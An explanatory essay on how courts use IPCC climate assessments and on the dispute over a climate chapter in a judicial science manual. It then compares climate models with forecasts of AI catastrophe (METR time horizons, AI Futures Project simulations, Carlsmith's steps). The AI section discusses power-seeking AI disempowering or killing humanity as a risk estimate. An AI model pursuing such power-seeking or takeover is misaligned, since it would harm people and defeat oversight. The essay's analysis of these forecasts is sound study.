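In 2012 the D.C. Circuit let EPA rely on assessment reports without examining the climate models behind them. Most courts that accept climate projections do much the same, usually with the IPCC's reports. MacCracken drew mainly on the IPCC's 2001 assessment for his Massachusetts declaration, and Chevron's lawyer used its fifth assessment to teach Judge Alsup climate science. Even the fisheries agency, which tested models one by one before it listed the bearded seal, chose them from those in the IPCC's 2007 report.

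Judges have good reason to prefer an assessment report to a single model, because a lawyer can find a study to support almost any position, and the report shows how that study compares with the rest. But the reports go out of date, as the IPCC's 2007 range for sea-level rise did, and they rarely cover a particular town.

In American trials, lawyers usually introduce an assessment report through an expert witness. Under federal rules, experts may rely on material that others in their field reasonably use, and lawyers may read passages from an authoritative work to the jury during an expert's testimony. The other side can cross-examine that expert about the report. Many foreign and international courts consult the reports more freely.

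### How the IPCC produces a report

The IPCC has 195 member governments, which agree on an outline for each report and, along with observer organisations, nominate authors. A bureau of elected scientists selects the authors. It chose 234 people from more than 60 countries for the 2021 volume on physical science.

IPCC authors write a first draft from the published literature and send it to outside experts. They then send a revised draft to experts and governments. Reviewers made about 78,000 comments on the 2021 volume. The authors must consider every comment and record a response, and review editors check that they have. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, comments and responses, so a lawyer can find out whether a reviewer raised a particular objection and how the authors answered it.

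Governments then approve the *Summary for Policymakers* line by line at a meeting that can last two weeks. They decide by consensus, so a few determined delegations can hold up a sentence. The authors attend and can reject wording that the chapters do not support. Governments accept the much longer chapters without debating each line.

This procedure tends to make the summary cautious, because authors can reject unsupported claims but can't make governments accept supported ones. In 2014, for example, governments removed charts from a summary on cutting emissions because the charts grouped countries by income.

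### Approval as a kind of admission

Courts commonly let one side use the other's earlier statements against it. A government that approved a sentence about rising seas in 2021 will struggle to persuade a judge in 2024 that the sentence is alarmist, particularly since its delegates could have objected.

Delegates who approve the summary agree that it fairly describes the research, but they do not admit that their country has broken the law or caused anyone's loss. Oil companies are not members of the IPCC and have not approved its summaries. The United States approved the 2021 summary but announced in January 2026 that it would withdraw from the IPCC, so plaintiffs will find it harder to use the seventh assessment against the US government by pointing to its approval.

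### The Dutch target in *Urgenda*

In *Urgenda* (2019), the Supreme Court of the Netherlands ordered the Dutch state to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The figure came from the IPCC's 2007 assessment, which reported that developed countries would need to cut emissions by 25 to 40% by 2020 in scenarios that limited greenhouse gases to the equivalent of 450 ppm of carbon dioxide.

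The state did not dispute that climate change was dangerous. It had aimed for a 30% cut in emissions until about 2011, when it lowered its target to a European one of 20%. The judges thought it had not properly explained why the lower figure was enough. They chose the bottom of the IPCC's range and left the government to decide how to reach it.

The range appeared in a chapter of the 2007 report, not in the summary that governments had approved line by line. Governments later cited the range at a series of climate conferences, including the one in Cancún in 2010, and those citations were better evidence of the state's agreement.

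The IPCC had also given the range for developed countries as a group. Researchers have to make assumptions about fairness to divide emissions cuts between rich and poor countries, and the court had to make another when it applied the group's minimum to one member. The 25% was therefore partly a political judgement, and the state's part in making it is a firmer basis for holding the state to it than climate physics alone.

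### Germany's carbon budget in *Neubauer*

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court used a carbon budget to decide *Neubauer v. Germany* (2021), in which young people challenged the country's climate law. A carbon budget is the amount of carbon dioxide people can still emit while having a given chance of keeping warming below a given level. Scientists can calculate one because warming is roughly proportional to the total carbon dioxide emitted.

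Germany's official advisory council on the environment put the country's remaining budget at 6.7 gigatonnes (billion tonnes) from 2020. Its method can be followed roughly in four steps:

- In 2018 the IPCC estimated that the world could emit another 800 gigatonnes from the start of that year and keep a two-thirds chance of staying below 1.75°C.
- Adding about 80 gigatonnes for 2016 and 2017, to count from the Paris climate agreement, gives 880.
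- Germany has about 1.1% of the world's population, and 1.1% of 880 is 9.7 gigatonnes.
- Germany emitted about 3 gigatonnes from 2016 to 2019, which leaves roughly 6.7.

The climate law let Germany emit about 813 million tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2020, falling to 543 million in 2030. If the decline is steady, the total over those eleven years is about 7.5 gigatonnes. Roughly 88% of German emissions are carbon dioxide, which comes to about 6.6 gigatonnes of that total. The judges also concluded that the law would largely use up the budget by 2030.

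Germany's budget depends heavily on the temperature limit and on how the world budget is divided. For an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, the IPCC put the world budget at 580 gigatonnes, and the same steps leave Germany only about 4.2 gigatonnes. If Germany's share instead matched its roughly 2% of current world emissions, its budget for 1.75°C would more than double.

The judges recognised this uncertainty and did not treat 6.7 gigatonnes as a legal limit. They upheld the targets up to 2030, but held that parliament had to take seriously the possibility that almost none of the emissions budget would be left afterwards. In that case, people in the 2030s would have to accept drastic restrictions on their freedom. The court struck down the law only to the extent that it lacked sufficient detail on cuts after 2030. Within months, parliament raised the 2030 target from 55% to 65% and moved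 the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

The court used an uncertain projection sensibly. It did not need to know the exact size of the carbon budget, because the law would leave Germany with little of it under any of the estimates the court was considering.

### Strasbourg and The Hague

The European Court of Human Rights took a similar approach in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland* (2024), a case brought by an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women. Older women are more likely than most people to die in heatwaves. The judges relied heavily on the IPCC, citing its rigorous method, its review and approval process, and its procedure for correcting errors. They also noted that neither Switzerland nor the intervening governments disputed its findings.

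The court found, by sixteen votes to one, that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life. A main criticism was that Switzerland had not quantified its remaining emissions, through a carbon budget or otherwise. Switzerland replied that no established method existed for calculating a national budget. This was true insofar as scientists cannot decide what share is fair, but the judges cited *Neubauer* and were not persuaded. Four women who had also applied as individuals lost because they had not shown that climate change affected them severely enough. The court could judge Swiss policy using the IPCC's general findings, but those findings were not enough to prove that a particular woman had been injured.

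In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on what international law requires states to do about climate change. It called the IPCC's reports the best available science on the causes, nature and consequences of climate change, and noted that the participating states agreed. Its judges had met IPCC scientists before the hearings. The court unanimously concluded that states must use stringent care to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that states failing to do so may owe reparation.

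The opinion is not binding, and it leaves the hardest question of proof to later cases. A state seeking compensation would still have to show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between another state's wrongful act and its own loss. Assessment reports help much less with showing that link. In the Peruvian farmer's claim against RWE, for example, the result depended on the flood risk to one house.

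### A reference book for American judges

The Federal Judicial Center, the research and education office of the US federal courts, first published the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* in 1994 as a guide to science for judges. Since 2011, it has produced the manual jointly with the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. Earth.Org Americas' *‘Political Attack’* (2026) reports more than 1,300 citations to the manual.

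The manual is especially valuable because judges can consult it privately. The lawyer Schachtman (2026) points out in *The FJC Retracts Climate Science Chapter in New Reference Manual* that judges are not supposed to research the disputed facts of a pending case on their own, and he describes the manual as an attempt to teach them science away from the parties' advocacy. Nancy Gertner, a retired federal judge, told Eos (2026) that she used it to supplement what lawyers told her and sometimes to replace it. Because judges consult the manual privately and nobody cross-examines its authors, it matters who writes it.

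The fourth edition came out on 31 December 2025 and included the manual's first chapter on climate science, by Jessica Wentz, a legal scholar, and Radley Horton, a climate scientist. Both work at Columbia University, where Wentz is a fellow of the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law. They said they wanted to help judges decide whether to admit climate evidence and how much weight to give it, and they called the IPCC the leading authority in the field. Only about four of the chapter's roughly 90 pages dealt with projections. Many more dealt with attribution, which matters most in suits for money.

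### The attorneys general object

On 29 January 2026, 27 Republican state attorneys general, led by John McCuskey of West Virginia, demanded that the Federal Judicial Center withdraw the chapter immediately. They argued that it put the judiciary on one side of disputes still before the courts. ProPublica (2026) reports that a group of them wrote to Congress on 2 February, calling the manual an attempt to "rig case outcomes".

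The center removed the climate chapter on 6 February. Its director, Judge Robin Rosenberg, informed McCuskey in a single sentence, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Cuts Climate Part of Science Manual After Backlash* (2026). She gave no reason, so the removal does not show whether the center doubted the science or how the authors had prepared the chapter, or wanted to avoid a political fight. Justice Elena Kagan's foreword still mentions climate science among the subjects judges will face, and the new chapter on artificial intelligence remains.

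The attorneys general also objected to some of the science itself. *Defending the Climate Science Reference Guide* (Wentz and Horton, 2026) recounts that the statements they attacked included that humans have unequivocally warmed the climate, that human influence is "extremely likely" to be the main driver of ocean warming, and that ocean acidification is "virtually certain". These were poor choices to attack, because "extremely likely" means at least 95% on the IPCC's likelihood scale and "virtually certain" means at least 99%, and oil companies have mostly accepted in court that people are warming the planet.

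The attorneys general had a stronger case on attribution. A judge who has read in an official manual that scientists can trace losses to particular companies may be less receptive to a defendant who says they cannot do so reliably. Michael Williams, West Virginia's solicitor general, complained that the chapter presented some questions as resolved while courts were still hearing them. Wentz told ProPublica that the major climate suits she knew of were about companies' responsibility, not about whether people cause warming. That answers the objection to the basic science but not the objection to attribution, which bears directly on responsibility. The chapter did, however, tell judges that they could encounter scientific uncertainty about whether climate change caused a plaintiff's injury and how much a defendant had contributed.

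The attorneys general also complained that the authors had not cited the five researchers who wrote the Energy Department's 2025 report. Gertner compared this to demanding equal time for people who think the Earth is flat. Her comparison fits disputes over the cause of recent warming, but not over the dollar value of one company's contribution to a heatwave, on which serious economists disagree. David Faigman, dean of a law school in San Francisco, argued more carefully that authors should know their field and present it fairly, but need not include every viewpoint.

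### Who wrote the chapter

The more damaging criticism concerned Michael Burger, the Sabin Center's executive director. Burger is also of counsel (an affiliated position) at Sher Edling, a law firm that represents many of the local governments suing oil companies. He, Wentz and Horton wrote a long law review article on attribution in 2020.

Roger Pielke Jr., a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, has long criticized how scientists and advocates use evidence on extreme weather. In *Who Actually Wrote the Climate Manual for Federal Judges* (Pielke, March 2026), he accused the chapter's authors of concealing Burger's role. He used an AI tool to compare the chapter with the 2020 article and found that 41 to 48% of two sections, on attribution methods and extreme events, matched the article word for word or nearly so.

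That overlap alone is weak evidence that Burger wrote the chapter. Wentz and Horton were two of the article's three authors. They disclosed in a footnote that they had adapted and excerpted their earlier work, and they thanked Burger in the acknowledgements. Wentz replied in the *Wall Street Journal* that Burger had written none of the chapter's text, and that the reused passages came from scientific sections she and Horton had written.

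Emails that the House Judiciary Committee's Republican staff published on 30 September 2026 strengthened the criticism. Pielke (2026), in *"Behind the Scenes" at the National Academies*, quotes them at length:

| Date | What the emails show |
|---|---|
| 29 December 2022 | The National Academies invite Burger to write the chapter and point to the 2020 article as a source |
| 6 March 2023 | The Federal Judicial Center tells him, Wentz and Horton that he should not be an author because he represents governments suing oil companies |
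| 7 March 2023 | Burger tells Wentz and Horton that he will keep contributing "behind the scenes" |
| 26 April 2023 | Wentz sends Horton a draft with Burger's edits and comments |
| 3 November 2023 | Wentz tells the center that she and Horton drew heavily on past work with Burger |
| April 2024 | Wentz and Horton discuss cutting the acknowledgements to ease concern about his role |

The judges and scientists overseeing the manual praised Burger for being open about his litigation work, but they decided that he should not be an author. He went on editing. Three days after sending Horton the draft, Wentz told Horton and Burger that she had changed the legal section in response to their comments. According to the committee's staff, she did not tell the center that Burger had given feedback on the draft.

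Pielke says the emails totally contradict Wentz's denial. They show that Burger helped to revise the chapter, which makes her statement misleading at best, but the passages he quotes do not establish whether any of Burger's own wording reached the printed version. The term "ghost author" is also open to dispute. Under the medical journal editors' standard that Pielke cites, an author must meet four conditions, including approving the final version and accepting responsibility for the work. Contributors who meet only some of them belong in the acknowledgements, where Burger was listed. The failure to tell the center about his involvement is the more serious problem, because its overseers had excluded him to protect the chapter's appearance of objectivity and could not judge whether that had worked.

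A related concern is that Wentz suggested a Sabin Center colleague, Michael Gerrard, as a reviewer. Beth Wiggins, the Federal Judicial Center's research director, agreed, but wrote that she would also like a reviewer of his standing from outside the Sabin Center and had not found one. Schachtman makes a similar complaint about the authors, who came from one university, had published together and shared a view of climate litigation. He would have preferred a "team of rivals". He acknowledges that he had not read the chapter, so his criticism is only about how the editors chose its authors.

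### What the emails do not settle about the science

A conflict of interest is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't prove the claim false. The IPCC published its finding on human influence before Burger edited anything in the chapter, and thousands of studies support that finding. The emails matter more where the authors had to use judgement, such as in deciding how firmly to describe the attribution of extreme events or how to explain its use in court.

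The manual's overseers had anticipated this risk. In the March 2023 email, Wiggins wrote that they wanted the chapter to reflect how difficult it is to attribute climate change and its effects to specific sources. Wiggins also warned that judges read the manual for science rather than law, and that a discussion of how courts should use attribution might show bias towards a legal position.

Pielke makes one accusation about the science that anyone can check. He says the chapter cut a quotation short so that the IPCC appeared to express confidence in attributing extreme events when it had not. If he is right, the chapter needed a correction, whoever drafted the sentence, because attribution matters in lawsuits for money. Even a serious error there would not affect the chapter's account of the greenhouse effect or of projected warming.

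The same distinction applies to the Energy Department's report. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the department had broken the law in how it set up and used its panel of five researchers. That ruling did not refute what they wrote about climate models, so the case against their conclusions has to rest on scientists' criticism of the evidence.

### The defence of the chapter

Marcia McNutt, president of the National Academy of Sciences, wrote to the *Wall Street Journal* that an oversight committee of judges and scientists had reviewed the draft and a second group of judges and scientists had then reviewed it anonymously. Wentz and Horton say the chapter met the same standards as every other. The American Geophysical Union and the American Meteorological Society called on the center to restore it.

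In March, 28 people who had helped write other parts of the manual published an open letter calling the removal a "political attack". They argued that judges would have to assess selective literature and paid witnesses without a carefully reviewed baseline, and that this could hurt both sides. For instance, a defendant could have used the chapter's account of uncertainty to challenge an overconfident expert.

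The defenders argue persuasively that outsiders had examined the chapter, but most of these defenders spoke before the emails became public. Peer reviewers can check whether a sentence is accurate and balanced, but they can't account for an editor's interests if nobody tells them about the editor. The IPCC's procedure offers more protection because it has included a formal conflict-of-interest policy since 2011, reviewers' comments are published, and each chapter has many more than two authors.

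### The National Academies change course

When the Federal Judicial Center removed the chapter, the National Academies kept it on their website. *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process* (Clark, 2026) reports that Republican attorneys general asked the Trump administration in March to revoke the Academies' federal grants, and that House Republicans asked in May for an investigation into whether to bar the Academies from federal funding. In July President Trump ordered officials to look at the Academies' contracts and grants. He had called the climate guidance "biased", "fraudulent" and "misleading", according to *National Academy of Sciences pulls climate chapter from judges’ manual* (Scientific American, 2026).

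On 7 August the National Academy of Sciences took the chapter down. Its *NAS to Conduct Process Review of Chapter in Reference Manual* (2026) announced an independent review of whether the Academy's own procedures had been adequate, and stated that the review was "not about the validity of climate science". The emails show that there were grounds for a review. The threat to the Academies' funding also gave them a strong reason to act, and it is unclear from the decision which mattered more.

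A spokesperson had expected the review to finish by the fall, but the National Academy of Sciences announced only on 15 October that the review was starting.

The House investigation also covers the Climate Judiciary Project, a programme of courses for judges run by the Environmental Law Institute, a research group. In *A Climate of Bias* (2026), a notice for a November hearing, the House Judiciary Committee's Republican majority accuses the institute of targeting judges likely to hear climate cases and presenting contested attribution science as settled. It also says the institute had no conflict-of-interest policy to keep climate litigators out of its courses. The hearing later moved to 1 December.

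The committee's documents include an exchange involving Roger Worthington, the lawyer an Oregon judge rebuked in the Multnomah County case. Daily Caller News Foundation's *Federal Scientist Shared Draft Climate Lesson For Judges With Lawyer* (2026) reports that Michael Wehner, a scientist at a federal laboratory, sent Worthington a draft lesson on attribution in March 2023, three months before the county sued. The institute says it has never communicated with Worthington, and he has declared under penalty of perjury that he did not write or edit its materials. Seeing a draft early is much less serious than editing one, but this draft was meant to teach judges about the kind of evidence Worthington's client would need.

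### Judging without the chapter

The manual never bound judges, and removing the chapter did not change the rules of evidence. Experts can still rely on the IPCC, and the attorneys general did not obtain a ruling that any climate projection is unreliable. Faigman expects that one judge may now cite the chapter while another questions it, which could lead to an appeal over the chapter.

Judges may notice the loss most when only one side brings a scientist, as happened in *Held*, or when the two sides' experts disagree about a method the judge does not know. The National Academies have also published a separate review of attribution science. Lawyers can offer that review as evidence and argue about it in open court, which they could not easily do with a chapter a judge had read in private. According to an article posted by SEEC, a coalition of House Democrats concerned with energy and the environment,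 the House science committee threatened the Academies with a subpoena shortly after the review's publication. Federal judges can also appoint their own expert, as German civil courts usually do, but they seldom use that power.

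## How projections of AI catastrophe are made, compared with climate models

Some AI researchers believe that advanced AI systems could kill a large part of humanity or permanently take control away from people. Several groups have estimated the date or probability of such a catastrophe, using four main methods: extending a trend in what AI systems can do, simulating how AI might speed up its own development, multiplying the probabilities of the steps leading to disaster, and asking experts. Trends and simulations only project when AI will reach a certain level of ability, so a probability of catastrophe has to come from multiplying the probabilities of the steps or from experts' judgement.

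### Extending a trend

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known trend in AI capabilities. It gives AI models a set of software tasks and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in that human time, at which it succeeds on half of the tasks. A model with a 12-hour horizon fails about half of the tasks that would take a person 12 hours, though it may work much faster than a person.

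METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, at about three and a half minutes and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, then

waiting time = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / present horizon)

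Suppose the target is a working month of 167 hours. Dividing 167 by 12 gives 13.9, or about 3.8 doublings. METR calculated three doubling times in January 2026, each from a different starting year:

| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Time from 12 hours to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | about 24.5 months |
| 2023 | 131 days | about 16 months |
| 2024 | 89 days | about 11 months |

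The forecaster's choice of starting year for the trend moves the projected date by more than a year. Counting from February 2026, a month-long horizon would arrive in early 2028, June 2027 or January 2027, depending on that choice. Critics of climate models made a similar choice when they measured warming from 1998.

The doubling times themselves are also uncertain. METR gives a range of 107 to 161 days for the trend since 2023, which would put the wait at 13 to 20 months. When METR changed its set of tasks, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, so the trend since 2023 became steeper partly because the test had changed. The data are weakest for the longest tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, and it estimated the times for the rest.

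Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found another problem. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but above 30 minutes the difficulty rises steadily. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Since models passed through the easier range in 2023 and 2024, a trend fitted to those years may overstate how fast the horizon will grow from 12 hours.

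### Simulating AI research

Extending a trend assumes that whatever drove past progress will continue at the same pace. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, built a simulation that drops this assumption. In its model, researchers and computing power produce better AI, which takes over more of the programming, speeding up the next round of research. The main milestone is the Automated Coder, which the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

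The group runs the simulation many times with different parameter values and uses the spread of resulting dates to express its uncertainty. Data support only some of these values, and the rest are guesses. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that the model has 33 parameters and that changing one of them could move the projected date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the one before.

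METR's simpler alternative has eight parameters. If AI does a fraction f of research tasks so fast that they take almost no time, and people do the rest, then

speed-up of research labour = 1 / (1 − f)

Automating half the research tasks doubles the speed of research, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. Progress speeds up by less, because research also needs computing power. In the model, the automated share of tasks rises along an S-shaped curve as computing power grows and software improves, and the faster research then improves the software further. The median run reaches 99% automation in 2032. The author spent about 15 hours on the project and does not put much weight on the exact date.

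In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two more ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. One uses company revenue, and the other uses "coding uplift", or how much faster AI makes programmers. For coding uplift, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, estimated that AI now makes programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. If AI now makes programmers only 4% faster, roughly the lowest figure Kokotajlo considers plausible, the same calculation gives 44 months.

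Estimates based on time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the three authors chose the parameters for all three methods and ran each one through the same model. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, although one of them had already seen the result of the simple uplift calculation. Agreement between climate models is better evidence because separate teams build them.

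The projected dates have moved a lot. When the group rebuilt its simulation in 2025, the new version put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had. This was mainly because the group had changed how it modelled research, and much less because of new evidence. In the first three months of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

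### Multiplying the steps

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, went beyond capability and estimated the probability of a catastrophe by 2070. He defined an existential catastrophe, roughly, as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. He broke the path to one into six steps and gave each a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened:

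| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that outperforms people at important tasks, makes plans and understands power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build such AI safely than to build a version that would seek power but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
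| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% but did not give new figures for the separate steps. He called his numbers unstable and subjective. When he tried low and high values for the steps, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

Small changes to the probabilities in a calculation like this can change the result a lot. If each of the first five were ten percentage points higher, the result would be 12%, and if each were ten points lower, it would be 1.8%. Few people could justify choosing 40% over 50% for a step that has never occurred.

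Multiplying the probabilities is valid here because each is conditional on the steps before it, but such probabilities are hard to estimate well. Carlsmith warns that people may not fully imagine a world in which the earlier steps have already happened, and so may set the later probabilities too low. People also hesitate to give any step a very high probability, so an argument with more steps tends to produce a lower estimate. A catastrophe could also happen without one of his steps, so if his figures are right, 5% is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. He thought such scenarios might add a percentage point or two.

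In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates argued that averages mislead when the probabilities of the steps could be wrong by factors of ten or more. His best estimate of the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI was about 1.6%, and he thought the true risk was more likely than not below 3%.

Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. The average is about 5%, while the geometric mean, which gives less weight to large values, is 1%. Bates is right that the average hides the good chance that the risk is very small. But someone who needs a single probability, for example to decide how much to spend on prevention, should use the average, because there is a 50% chance that the risk is 10%.

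### Asking experts

AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed thousands of AI researchers about AI's future. Its 2023 survey asked some of them when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do so in every occupation. The median answers were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The two dates should have been close, because occupations consist of tasks. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast and that the wording of the question influenced their answers.

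The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get more considered answers. In late 2022 it ran a tournament lasting several months, in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events such as elections, tried to persuade one another. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, quote the results for the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

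| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | near zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The median AI expert put the risk about eight times as high as the median superforecaster did. Few people changed their minds during the tournament, although the organisers offered money for persuading others. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the written explanations rarely used quantitative models, especially to estimate how likely a bad outcome would be once powerful AI existed.

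The IPCC also lets its authors base a likelihood on experts' views, but a climate scientist who judges a heatwave "very likely" can usually start from model runs and measurements that other scientists can check. Participants in the tournament had little evidence of this kind to share.

### What climate models have that these lack

The time-horizon formula has the same form as the warming formula, with a doubling time in place of climate sensitivity. Physicists can explain why each doubling of carbon dioxide adds about the same amount of warming, but nobody has found a comparable law that requires AI models' time horizons to double at regular intervals. The trend could slow if companies ran short of chips or speed up if AI took over more of the research.

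But climate projections rest on more than physics. AI projections are much more like the weaker climate evidence, such as estimates of economic damage and Hansen's warning about ice sheets, than like a projection of global temperature.

Hindcasts, which test a model against past data, are the hardest thing to supply for AI projections. Past projections of global temperature have mostly matched observations well, but METR concludes in its note on the simpler AI model that testing it on data from before 2026 is "likely not feasible". AI automated very little AI research before 2025, so past data contain almost none of the effect the model is meant to project, and there is no past AI catastrophe to test against.

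AI forecasters also lack an agreed set of scenarios. The AI Futures Project now forecasts what would happen if AI advanced as fast as is technically feasible, without any government slowing it down. These forecasts are projections in the climate modellers' sense, but they cover only one scenario. Carlsmith's 5%, by contrast, includes his guesses about how companies and governments will behave, so a reader cannot use it to tell how much a new law would reduce the risk.

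One reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay thought agreed scenarios might be impossible for AI. Climate modellers can describe a world in which nobody tries to cut emissions, but AI has no clear path "without safety measures" to compare others with. AI companies try to make their products controllable as part of ordinary development, because customers want products that do what they are told. This difficulty does not rule out more limited scenarios, such as the same growth in computing power with and without a requirement for outside testing.

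### Capability is not catastrophe

Carlsmith's table separates the arrival of powerful AI from the harm it might do. If such AI were certain to exist by 2070, the probability of the first step would rise from 65% to 100%, and with the other figures unchanged, the probability of catastrophe would rise only from 5.1% to 7.9%. The other figures might also change, since an early arrival would leave less time to make the systems safe. But most of the uncertainty is about questions such as whether AI will seek power and whether people will manage to stop it, which can't be answered from trends in software tasks.

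*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, illustrates the gap between projections of AI catastrophe and climate models. It describes AI taking over AI research and becoming far more capable than people within about a year. In one ending, AI kills humanity, and in the other, people slow development down and survive. The model of AI progress behind the scenario cannot determine which ending is more likely.

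Success on capability tests may not carry over to ordinary work. According to the article on time horizons doubling every seven months, maintainers of software projects rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed a popular test's automatic checks, because the code was poor or broke the projects' conventions. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially but that models did worse on work that required judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

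In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor and writer Ramez Naam cites data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, and concludes that the tasks AI can handle in real work are much shorter than METR's chart or *AI 2027* suggests. He found that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October 2026. Researchers can check benchmark answers automatically, which favours tidy problems over the messy ones that take up much of a working day.

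This criticism gives more reason to doubt the projected dates than to doubt the case for concern. If AI is worse at real work than at tests, systems capable enough to be dangerous will probably arrive later than projected, but the delay does not imply that they will be safe.

### How the forecasts have done

The AI Futures Project has graded its own predictions, which few forecasters do in such detail. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the pace in the scenario:

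| Measure | *AI 2027* | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The authors got 65% by averaging by category, because 7 of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power. Weighting every prediction equally raises the average to 75%. In August 2026 they revised their estimate to between 70 and 90%.

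The time-horizon prediction was awkward to grade because the authors' original graph contained an error. Actual progress was 66% as fast as on that graph, but 104% as fast as in a typical run of the model behind it. The authors disclosed the error themselves, but readers in April 2025 had only the incorrect graph.

Other forecasters have been too cautious on some measures. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey that asked people at the start of 2025 to predict AI developments that year. According to the AI Futures Project, the respondents expected only about half the revenue that the leading AI companies earned. But the respondents were too optimistic about the coding benchmark SWE-bench, predicting 88% when the best score was 81%.

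*I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a similar experience that a METR researcher had in early 2026. When the researcher made the forecasts, the best model had a time horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. A month later, the forecasts for software engineering already looked much too conservative.

In November 2026 METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks nearly twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. *AI 2027* had predicted that AI would speed up software research by a factor of 1.9 by the end of 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary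 on the study, Zvi wrote that progress was now several months ahead of that scenario. He noted that the AI forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

The match is less exact than it looks, because METR measured how fast Anthropic's models improved, which depends on more than the speed of software research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it could help competitors. METR acknowledged that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. Nobody outside the two organisations can fully check this estimate, whereas climate scientists can rerun one another's models.

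These forecasts have missed in both directions, so a reader cannot correct the next one just by moving it earlier or later. They still form a track record, which grows every year, but it covers predictions of capability and revenue and cannot show whether an estimated probability of extinction is accurate.

### Whether the probabilities are fit for policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who quoted the tournament results, think governments should not base policy on such probabilities. They argue that there are only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. A forecaster can use the record of similar events, as car insurers do, but no similar event exists for human extinction by AI. A forecaster can also reason from a reliable theory. Astronomers use physics and observations of thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often large ones occur, but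 technology and politics do not follow laws of that kind.

That leaves personal judgement, which people might still trust if the forecaster had a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that no record could be long enough. One forecaster always gives the true probability of an event. Another does the same, except that they never give a figure below 1%, so they greatly overstate the rarest risks. Under a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show with 95% confidence that the first forecaster is better. This is because their forecasts differ only for events with a true probability below 1%, and the difference in score for those events is tiny.

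They also suspect that published estimates are too high. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules also impose an unlimited penalty on a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens, which encourages high guesses.

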